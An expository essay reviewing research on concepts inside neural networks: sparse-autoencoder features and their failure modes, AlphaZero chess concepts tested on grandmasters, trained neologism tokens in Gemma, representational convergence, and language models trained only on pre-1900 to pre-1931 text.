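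The penalty also makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate strengths. For example, reducing the Arabic strength from 2 to 1.95 lowers the loss from 0.2 to 0.1975. Newer designs avoid this. TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest strengths, and JumpReLU autoencoders set any strength below a learned threshold to zero. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses both kinds on current open-weight models, with hundreds of features active at a time out of tens of thousands or more.

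### What the first large dictionaries contained

Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, applied the method to a language model with one layer of 512 units. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and focused on the one with 4,096. A feature in that dictionary responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 percent of the text, but 81 percent of the places where the feature was active and 98 percent of those where it was strongly active. The unit that best matched the feature responded to a mixture of languages.

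The autoencoder is trained only on activations, so the researchers could use the effects of those activations as an independent check. Removing the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. They also trained a second model from different random weights and looked for each feature's closest match there. The median correlation between matched features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for matched units.

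Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Their three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at once, and these accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the activations. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder had seen only activations from text. Other features responded to the same idea in several languages, or to both insecure code and abstract discussion of security flaws. Strengthening a feature changed the model's output to match what the feature responded to.

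These features meet the standard of a reusable representation better than most probe results do, because they group very different inputs and affect behaviour. All of them have familiar meanings, but both teams chose their detailed examples partly because the meanings were easy to check, so the examples cannot show how many features lack a familiar meaning.

### How features get their names

A dictionary is only a list of numbered directions. To label a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most, and a person or another language model describes what the passages have in common. Language models do most of the labeling because nobody could label 34 million features by hand.

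Other tests then score the label. In simulation, a language model uses the label to predict how active the feature will be on each word of new text. In detection, the model picks out the passages that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, which takes less compute than simulation, the model gets passages with some words marked and judges whether the marked words fit the label.

In Bricken and colleagues' dictionary, labels fit features much better than single units. One of the researchers rated examples of both for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for units. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and 0 meant that the rater could not guess at a meaning. In another test, Claude used the labels to judge which words a feature or unit made more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for units,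 compared with 50 percent for guessing.

We cannot tell from these averages how many features resist labelling. Before scoring, the researchers had also set aside 460 of the 4,096 features (11 percent) because they were never or almost never active. In Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, 65 percent of the features were "dead", meaning inactive over 10 million tokens. Most dead features are probably failures of training, but a feature for a concept that is useful only in very rare circumstances could also appear dead.

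Labels also describe strong activations better than weak ones. When the Arabic feature was barely active, only 25 percent of the text was Arabic. The rest may be noise, the direction may be slightly wrong, or the feature may represent something broader than its name.

A low score is just as ambiguous, because the feature could be meaningless or nobody may have recognised its meaning. Bricken and colleagues found an example of the second. Their dictionary had three features for base64 text. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits, but the third followed no obvious rule. Its strong response to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces, was the clue that it responded to base64 encoding ordinary text rather than other data. A hasty researcher could have discarded the feature as uninterpretable or labelled it "base64", which would be true but would miss this distinction.

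Some methods can only give features familiar names. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) applies a sparse autoencoder to CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, and names each feature using the representations of words from a large vocabulary. A feature can therefore get a name even when no word on the list matches it well. Newer labelling systems such as *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) produce free descriptions, which can express far more but still consist of existing words.

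### Similar scores from random networks

A high score may also have little to do with what the network learned. Number units appear even in untrained image networks, so dictionaries also need to be checked against untrained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared dictionaries from the trained models with dictionaries from versions whose weights were random, labelling and scoring 100 features for each dictionary. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the random versions scored about as well as the trained ones.

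In a further control, the researchers gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared, and scores fell to about chance. This suggests that scores are higher in an ordinary random network because each word always starts from the same vector. An autoencoder can then find a feature for a single word, such as "file", and the label "the word 'file'" describes it very well. Such a feature reflects the text more than anything the network computes.

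Heap and colleagues then measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different words. The spread increased from layer to layer in trained models, as expected if later features are more abstract, but stayed low in random models. This fits an earlier control by Bricken and colleagues, who shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and found many features for single words but no others they could interpret.

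The result therefore casts more doubt on the scores than on the features. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may still capture more from trained models than from random ones. A feature that responds to one idea in several languages is hard to explain as a by-product of single words, whatever score its label gets.

### Different dictionaries, different features

Even when features depend on training, which ones are found changes with the size of the dictionary. When Bricken and colleagues increased the size from 512 to 4,096 features, one base64 feature became three, which they call feature splitting. They conjectured that a large enough dictionary would reveal the network's "true features".

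In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether small dictionaries miss features that larger ones contain. They used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and Google's Gemma 2. They moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size.

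Large dictionaries have the opposite fault of merging separate features, because merging lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" by two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. For a blue square, a dictionary that keeps them separate has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single "blue square" feature, pointing halfway between the two, gives the same activation with a strength of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41. For three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six features and a large one nine, one for each combination. The large dictionary would then make a network that had learned colour and shape separately look as if it had learned "blue square" as a single pattern.

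To see how common such merging is, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary. It rewrote each direction as a combination of about four simpler ones. The parts of the Albert Einstein feature included science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The parts accounted for only 55 percent of the variation in the directions, so many features may contain something their parts don't capture.

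An unfamiliar feature could therefore be a combination that the autoencoder made because it reduced its training loss, rather than a new concept. It also matters whether a feature recurs. The close matches between Bricken and colleagues' two models are encouraging, but *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

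### Gaps in general features

The sparsity term can also make a general feature fail to activate on some inputs it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word in *A is for Absorption*. One feature in a Gemma 2 dictionary was active on most words that start with S but not on "short". The model could still spell "short", and a linear probe could still detect its first letter.

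The missing information was in another feature, for the word "short" itself. This feature's direction pointed slightly towards "starts with S", and it was about five times as strong on "short" as the general feature usually was, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S component, the "short" feature no longer had much effect on the model's spelling. They call this pattern "feature absorption".

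Absorption lets the autoencoder use one fewer active feature, just as merging "blue" and "square" does. Every "short" starts with S, so the feature for "short" can also represent the first letter, and the general "starts with S" feature can stay off. In a test with four artificial features, the autoencoder recovered all of them perfectly when they occurred independently. When one occurred only together with another, the autoencoder's feature for the more general one stopped responding when both were present. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss in this situation. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more often in larger and sparser dictionaries.

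This is a serious problem because most concepts have narrower concepts under them. A researcher who found a general feature with strange exceptions might mistake the exceptions for an unfamiliar concept, when the network actually groups the cases normally. Checking the label against the passages that activate the feature would not reveal the mistake, because those passages don't include the missing cases.

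### Features that are not single directions

All these methods assume that a feature is a direction with a strength. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They excluded features that divide into independent parts, as a location might divide into latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as breeds of dog.

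Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which is a good candidate for a feature that needs two dimensions. Each of a day's two coordinates limits what the other can be, and neither alone shows that Sunday comes just before Monday. A sparse autoencoder tends to represent such a circle with many directions, because using one or two features per day is sparser than using the same few for every day. Each direction may get a correct label, such as "Monday", without the circle itself appearing in the list of features.

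Engels and colleagues recovered the circles by grouping similar dictionary directions and plotting the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 they found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. By intervening on two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they showed that the models use the circles for days and months to answer questions that require counting forward, much as the small network used angles to add on a clock. The concept of a weekly cycle therefore depends on how several dictionary entries are arranged, and labelling the entries one at a time would miss it.

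### Discovering concepts versus acting on them

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) summarises practical comparisons in which sparse autoencoders also did badly. In one evaluation, researchers trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player. Classifiers that used the dictionary features did no better than those that used the original activations. In another evaluation, with 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected the concepts better, and asking a model to mention a concept worked better than strengthening the matching feature. Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded by giving autoencoders a lower priority.

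Peng and colleagues reply that the researchers in these tests already knew which concept to look for. That makes the detection result unsurprising, because the autoencoder computes its features from the activations and cannot add information to them. They argue that autoencoders are much better suited to discovering concepts that nobody has specified in advance.

In one of their examples, a model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model wrote the second line, and interventions confirmed that it was planning its rhyme. When a model added 36 and 59, one active feature stood for adding a number near 40 to a number near 50. English has no word for that category, though it is easy to describe. Researchers have also used feature dictionaries to find which properties of news headlines predict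 clicks, and people rated the resulting hypotheses as more helpful than those from other methods.

The reply is partly convincing, because a list of candidates can be useful even if some entries are unreliable. It does not address absorption or merging, but later tests can catch some of those errors. Newer methods also try to tie features more closely to what a network does. Transcoders use the activations at one layer to reconstruct the output of a later layer. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) starts from the model's output and works backwards, training the features at each layer to predict those at the next. Such features are more likely to be ones the network uses, but because they are sparse, they may still merge or absorb one another.

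However, Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" only in the sense that the researcher could not have said in advance that it would answer the question. They note that the concept itself may be familiar. Surprise, for example, is a familiar idea even to someone who did not expect it to predict clicks. Their procedure also requires each candidate feature to be described in words, because a language model checks the feature by reading its description and marking which texts fit. A feature that nobody can describe cannot be tested this way.

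## Concepts for which people have no word

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested a network's unfamiliar concepts by showing chess grandmasters examples of each one, without describing it, and checking whether the players improved.

### Two overlapping sets

Been Kim, one of those researchers, pictures human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, H and M. H − M contains the concepts only people have, and M − H contains those only machines have. In the abstract of *Beyond interpretability*, a 2022 ICLR talk, Kim describes the ultimate goal as a language that would let people learn from AI.

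According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), her example was the Go program AlphaGo. Its move 37 in the second game against Lee Sedol surprised both Lee and the commentators. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo had recognised a general pattern on the board that people had not thought of and still have not identified.

A surprising move is weak evidence of a new concept, because a program can also find such a move by calculating further than people do. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, name two other possible sources of superhuman play: new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. They call both superhuman knowledge. M − H therefore includes new uses of familiar concepts, so it could have members without containing any new concepts.

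The border between the sets is also hard to draw. Hewitt and colleagues expect that even concepts that seem shared would differ on close inspection. They propose calling the concept behind the sentiment unit "sentiment_M", as a reminder that it may not match the human idea. This is sensible advice for researchers, who tend to see familiar things in networks. But if every small difference made a separate concept, the sets would barely overlap, and two people would rarely share a concept either.

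### Searching AlphaZero for new chess concepts

McGrath and colleagues had found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, and Schut and colleagues looked for others. AlphaZero chooses moves using a network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search that follows possible sequences of moves. To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late, the researchers compared two versions of different strength and kept the positions where the versions preferred different moves.

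For each position, they compared the sequence of moves that the search chose with sequences it rejected. Let z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ be the network's activations at one layer after t moves of each. They looked for a concept vector v such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

If AlphaZero's plan was to avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Among the vectors that fit, they preferred the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero. (In practice the method also needs a minimum gap, since a vector made entirely of zeros satisfies the condition as written.)

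Suppose a layer has two units. For the chosen sequence, the activations are (0.2, 0.9) after one move and (0.3, 1.2) after two. For the rejected sequence, they are (0.5, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.6). The vector (0, 1) fits because 0.9 is more than 0.4 and 1.2 is more than 0.6. The vector (1, 0) fails at the first move because 0.2 is less than 0.5.

The layers the researchers searched have so many units that some vector will separate almost any two sequences, so a vector that fits may not represent a concept. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues therefore tested the method on known concepts in the study's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. For strategic themes from a standard set of chess puzzles, the vectors met their conditions in 92 percent of new cases. Strengthening a theme's vector inside the network also helped AlphaZero solve more puzzles on that theme, so the vectors could influence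 its play.

### Two filters

The first filter tested whether another network, the student, could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the concept's test positions. Schut and colleagues trained it on some prototypes, which are positions that fit the concept vector, and tested it on others. They trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

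The copy trained on prototypes improved much more on the concept. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes improved it as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. It also did better than the other copy on random positions, so the prototypes may partly have been better chess training in general. Requiring that the student not already know the concept removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

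The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network. They then counted the independent directions in which the activations varied:

| | Human games | AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 |

AlphaZero's games varied in slightly fewer directions at the input but in more at these two later layers. To score a single concept, the researchers rebuilt its vector as a weighted sum of k directions from each set of games:

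novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if the score was positive for every k they tried, which removed a further 27.1 percent.

This filter measures novelty only indirectly, because both sets of activations come from AlphaZero. It shows that a pattern of activity fits AlphaZero's games better than human games. The filter could therefore accept a concept that grandmasters understand but rarely get the chance to use. It could also reject a concept that is new to people if they often reach positions that call for it without noticing it.

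### Four grandmasters

The players named in the preprint are Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, without any label or description of the concept, before trying new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

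| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

(The published table gives the last player's second score as 7 of 15, but the gain it reports fits 7 of 16.)

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but it is at least 0.32 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, which is still unlikely to be due to chance.

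The cause of the gain is less clear. Schut and colleagues describe no control group, so we don't know how players would have done on the second set without studying the solutions. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two sets at random, but each set had only four puzzles per concept, so one could easily have been less difficult. The players may also have simply learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that top players already look for non-obvious ideas. A second group of players studying AlphaZero's solutions to random positions, as the second student network did, would have shown how much of the gain came from the particular concepts.

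Some of the players' comments suggest that the scores understate what they learned. On the second set, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another, which counted as wrong.

### A new concept, or familiar ones weighed differently?

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved White's bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where Black could chase it away with a pawn, then retreated to the grandmaster's square. This drew the pawn forward and weakened the defence of Black's king. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a bishop and a knight, together worth 6. White comes out better if the pawn has advanced, but otherwise loses.

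Players already know about provoking pawn moves and sacrificing queens. Schut and colleagues agree that these ideas are familiar but say that combining them in these positions is new. They also admit that it may not be clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common.

The preprint suggests that AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to the value of the pieces in a position and more to space and activity. Suppose a sacrifice gives up 3 points of material and gains 2 units of space. A player who values each unit of space at 1 point would reject it, because −3 + 2 = −1. A player who values each unit at 2 points would accept it, because −3 + 4 = +1. Both players have the concepts MATERIAL and SPACE, and they disagree only about the weights.

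The weight AlphaZero gives each factor probably also depends on the position, since the queen sacrifice works only when the pawn has advanced. A general rule about when material matters less could be a concept. Chess players already have one such concept, "compensation", an advantage that makes up for lost material.

To test whether a concept is only a new weighting of known concepts, researchers could predict its score in each position from their scores. If a weighted sum predicted it well, the concept would be a recombination in even the strictest sense. Schut and colleagues drew a graph of links between the new concepts and known ones, in which the concept in the bishop puzzle was linked to space and to recapturing pieces. But the graph doesn't show how much of the concept those links leave unexplained.

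The study gives reasonable evidence that AlphaZero has reusable patterns that some of the world's best players were not using, but much weaker evidence that any of these patterns contains a basic concept that people lack.

### An unexpected feature in image networks

Researchers have also found features that had no name but turned out to be easy to describe. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of units in an early layer of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Fifteen units responded when one side of a small region had fine detail and the other side was smooth. This pattern often occurs where a sharply focused object meets a blurred background, such as around a hummingbird's head feathers. The researchers had expected units for edges and curves, but not these.

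They checked their interpretation by generating images that activated each unit strongly and by looking at the photographs that activated it most. They also made artificial patterns, varying the difference in detail between their two sides and the angle of the line dividing them. Each unit preferred a narrow range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle.

The network builds these detectors from two groups of units in the previous layer, one for fine detail and one for coarse detail. A detector's weights from the fine-detail units are positive on one side and negative on the other, and its weights from the coarse-detail units have the opposite signs. The next layer uses the detectors mainly to find the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 units in that layer with the strongest connections to the detectors, eight help to detect boundaries.

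Similar detectors appeared in three other networks, always between 29 and 33 percent of the way through the layers. The researchers also found likely examples in a network trained on photographs of places instead of objects. The feature is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

The detectors had no standard name, but a short phrase describes them well, so they were outside the human vocabulary only in a weak sense. Photographers even have a word, "bokeh", for the look of an out-of-focus background. People may have lacked a name for this kind of contrast because they had little reason to talk about it.

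### Teaching a frozen model a new word

When people need to refer to something often, they invent a word for it. Hewitt and colleagues proposed inventing words for communicating with language models. These words could teach a model a human idea or let people refer to one of the model's own ideas, such as "good_M" for its standard of a good answer.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested this mainly on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model. They added one new token to its vocabulary, with a vector that started as a copy of an ordinary word's vector. To each question they added a request such as "Give me a ~ answer", with the new token in place of "~", and they trained the model to prefer answers with a chosen property over its usual ones. They froze the model's existing weights, so training changed only the new token's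 vector.

The researchers trained a separate word for each of seven behaviours, using 2,100 examples per word, and tested each word on 100 new questions. They scored each word by the percentage of the gap it closed between the model's usual behaviour and the training answers. For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training answers for the single-sentence word averaged 1.2, so closing 98 percent of the gap means answering in about two sentences.

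They also asked Gemma what each word meant, and tested its replies by putting them in the prompt in place of the word:

| Behaviour | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
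| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions are surprisingly good, given that the training data contained no descriptions of the new words. For the wrong-answer word, Gemma described "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". However, the descriptions in the table are partly the work of a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which condensed Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word into a single instruction. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that for the "like" word, Gemini may have detected how often Gemma used "like" in its answers, whether or not Gemma had described the pattern.

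### "Give me a lack answer"

In an informal experiment, the same researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of a word trained to produce single-sentence answers, and one was "lack". When they added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65 percent of the way to the length of the training answers. Asked for a lack answer about tiramisu, Gemma gave a recipe that included the words "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat."

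The effect carried over to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that has the same effect on models even though it seems unrelated to a human reader.

"Lack" may be less alien than it seems, since a person given such an odd request might also guess that something should be left out. Google built both models, so they may share habits that other companies' models don't have. Many of the other synonyms seem related to the ordinary word whose vector the new token started from. The wrong-answer word and the word for flattery both started from "single". The most common synonyms for the wrong-answer word were "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini", and those for the flattery word included "unique" and "unrivaled". A strange synonym may therefore reflect where training started more than a hidden machine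 concept.

### Does the new word add a concept?

Training a new word changes only the word's vector, e, and not the layers that process it. If f is the frozen model, its answer to a question is f(e, question). Given the right vector, the model could therefore have produced the same answers before training. This suggests that the word points to something already in the model.

Comparisons with ordinary instructions also support this view. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) trained two new words on Mistral 7B, an open model. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5 percent of the gap and a plain instruction closed 94.8 percent. For answers suited to children, the instruction closed 85.7 percent and the new word 69.2 percent.

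The researchers created the training answers for these behaviours by giving another model plain instructions, such as to answer in under 50 words, so the concepts were bound to be ones that words could express.

One of Hewitt and colleagues' experiments is harder to explain this way. They trained a new word for answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than it assigned to a reference answer. Gemma has no access to Gemini's probabilities, and no everyday word describes the property. The new word succeeded 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent when the prompt contained five examples instead. The property may still be a combination of familiar ones, such as a certain tone or length. The researchers think part of the word's meaning came from short answers that also had a high probability under Gemini.

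The library comparison is also imperfect. The model's ordinary words occupy only a finite number of points in vector space, and training can move e anywhere between or beyond them. Hewitt and colleagues found that some of the trained vectors were unusually long. Such a vector might produce activity that no ordinary text produces. Researchers could check this by removing the direction that a plain request for short answers activates. If the new word then stopped working, it had been activating the same representation.

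A word that only points to a concept can still be useful because it can combine with other words. When the Mistral researchers asked for an answer that was "not" or "anti-" their word for child-friendly, the answers became more technical. But when they used both of their new words together, the answers closed only 23.4 percent of the child-friendly gap. In Rule and Piantadosi's terms, the new word works like a chunk, which lets the model use a pattern of behaviour as one unit.

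### Do networks converge on the same concepts?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, an idea they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. If people's representations match the one models converge on, concepts that only machines have should become rarer as models improve.

Much of the evidence comes from comparing image networks with language models. Researchers take about a thousand captioned pictures, give the pictures to one model and the captions to the other, and find the k nearest neighbours of each item in each model's activations. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

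overlap = average of (number of shared neighbours) / k

With 1,024 items and k = 10, unrelated models would share about 1 percent of neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues found that more capable models share more neighbours, and that their overall patterns of similarity also match more closely.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some of this convergence came from how it was measured. For many of the measures that compare whole patterns, the score expected by chance rises with the number of units in a layer. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and larger models have more pairs to choose from (1,024 for two 32-layer models, compared with 144 for two 12-layer models).

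They corrected for both problems by shuffling the captions many times and recording the best score each time. If τ is a score that few shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.5 with τ = 0.4 becomes about 0.17. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between language ability and one widely used measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed about which items were close to each other, but not about how close.

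Later work narrowed the claim in a different way. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) linked all the items in each model by the shortest possible tree of connections and counted the links that two trees shared. More capable models also shared more links, so the convergence is not limited to small neighbourhoods. The agreement weakened when the lengths of the links had to match as well. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) arranges such criteria from weak to strong and points out that the hypothesis is a claim about the strongest kind of agreement, while the evidence for it comes from a criterion near the weak end.

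*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers also disagree about what the models are converging on. Gröger and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the convergence partly to similar training data. If that is the main reason, models trained on human text and photographs, which AlphaZero did not have, may simply be converging on what people choose to write about and photograph.

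*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures do not show that two models represent the same things. Two networks might both group a cow seen at dusk with a horse, one because it represents horses and mistakes the cow for one, the other because it represents large four-legged shapes. The paper recommends looking at how models use their representations in tasks.

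The main problem with using these tests to study unnamed concepts is that they compare models with each other. Networks could agree on a concept that people don't have, and convergence would then make that concept more stable instead of removing it. High-low frequency detectors came close to this, since several networks had them before anyone had named them. The tests also use pictures that someone has already captioned, so they provide little evidence about things nobody has described.

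In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues accept that the gap between model and human concepts seemed to narrow as models approached human ability, but they argue that it will widen as models surpass people. Superhuman ability alone does not imply a wider gap, because a system can beat people by using the same concepts faster or more accurately.

### Are long descriptions enough?

A different objection is that existing words are enough. Someone could describe an unnamed machine concept with a long combination of them, and if nobody could, nobody could understand the concept either.

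Hewitt and colleagues accept that a description may exist for any concept, but reply that a long one is hard to use. Without the word "house", we would have to repeat its definition every time we mentioned one, and we could not easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good reason to invent words, but by accepting that a description may exist, they give up the stronger claim that some machine concepts are beyond our existing language. Concepts without a word then differ from the others only in the length of their descriptions, which depends on the vocabulary we start from.

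The length of a description can still matter. A person with a hundred-page description of one of AlphaZero's concepts could not apply it during a game, so the description would not give them the concept.

Schut and colleagues make the related point that any description of a new chess concept will resemble familiar concepts because it has to use familiar words. They are right that this resemblance does not prove the concept is old, but their argument also means that no description could count against their claim of novelty. Performance is therefore the main test. The grandmasters improved without any description, but until someone repeats the experiment with a control group, we cannot tell how much of that improvement came from the concepts.

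## Can a language model reach ideas that came after its training text?

It is hard to tell whether AlphaZero's chess concepts are new, because nobody knew in advance what a new one would look like. A cleaner test is to train a language model only on text written before a scientific discovery and see whether the model makes that discovery. Researchers already know what the discovery is, and the dates on the documents should guarantee that it isn't in the training text. Jeffrey Heninger predicted that a system trained on classical physics would not invent quantum mechanics, and this kind of test is about as close as anyone has come to checking his prediction.

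### The 1911 test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and testing whether it could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that if it succeeded, "that would be AGI" (artificial general intelligence). In an earlier interview, discussed in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he asked whether a system that plays Go like a world champion could have invented Go. He wants systems that produce their own hypotheses. This is closer to what Ord calls hyperpolation, or Boden transformational creativity, than to solving a problem someone else has posed.

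The choice of 1911 makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein's special relativity of 1905 covered only observers moving at constant velocity. In 1907, while writing a review of it, he had what he later called the happiest thought of his life: a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. In Newton's physics, a body's gravitational mass m_g determines how strongly gravity pulls it, and its inertial mass m_i determines how strongly it resists. Its acceleration is therefore

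a = (m_g / m_i) · g

Experiments had shown that a body's inertial and gravitational masses are equal to within about one part in a billion, so all bodies fall at the same rate. They would also seem to fall at the same rate in a closed box accelerating through empty space, because the floor would accelerate toward them. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, which is now called the equivalence principle.

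Einstein published this idea in the 1907 review. A model trained on everything up to 1911 could have learned it from that text, and would then only have to find the mathematics of curved space and the right equations. That would still be astonishing, but testing whether a model can reach the original insight requires a cutoff before the review.

### Three models trained on old text

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion weights, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. The Chinese journalist 张 (2026) describes the project in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"), drawing on a feature in *Nature*. Hla hoped that the model would arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He gave it observations that physicists could already make at the time, such as the photoelectric effect,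 and the thought experiment about the accelerating box, usually told with an elevator.

In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but does not give each one more energy, which is odd if light is a wave. GPT-1900 once suggested that light breaks up into a large number of separate pulses. This is close to Einstein's light quanta, but his explanation also needs a formula for the energy of each quantum:

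E = hf

Here f is the light's frequency and h is a constant. An electron escapes only if a single quantum has enough energy, so red light may release none, however bright it is. The picture of separate pulses does not predict this by itself. Most of the model's other answers failed, and 张 reports that it usually imitated phrases from old physics books without understanding how the phenomena were related.

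Hla also built a sister model with a cutoff just before Einstein's 1905 papers. According to mhla's model card, *GPT-1905*, it was trained on about 40 billion tokens, and its knowledge includes Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of electrons, but not special relativity or the photon.

The largest of these models is talkie, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, suggest testing it on inventions and discoveries that came soon afterwards, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. They have started with something simpler, the programming language Python, which appeared decades after the cutoff.

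Each prompt contained a few examples of Python functions and then a new problem. The researchers compared a series of historical models with modern models of the same design trained on web pages. They gave each model 100 attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The historical models did far worse but improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples.

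The most interesting solution concerned a cipher. The prompt included a function that moves every letter five places along the alphabet, so the letter in position x goes to

(x + 5) mod 26

The model had to write the function that decodes the result, and it did so by changing the plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but people in 1930 already knew how to undo a cipher, so the model connected an old idea to notation that was new to it. A one-character change is also fairly easy to find by chance in 100 attempts.

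Levine and colleagues regard talkie as a first step. In April 2026 they were training a successor at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and hoped to release it that summer. They estimate that more than a trillion tokens of historical text exist, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

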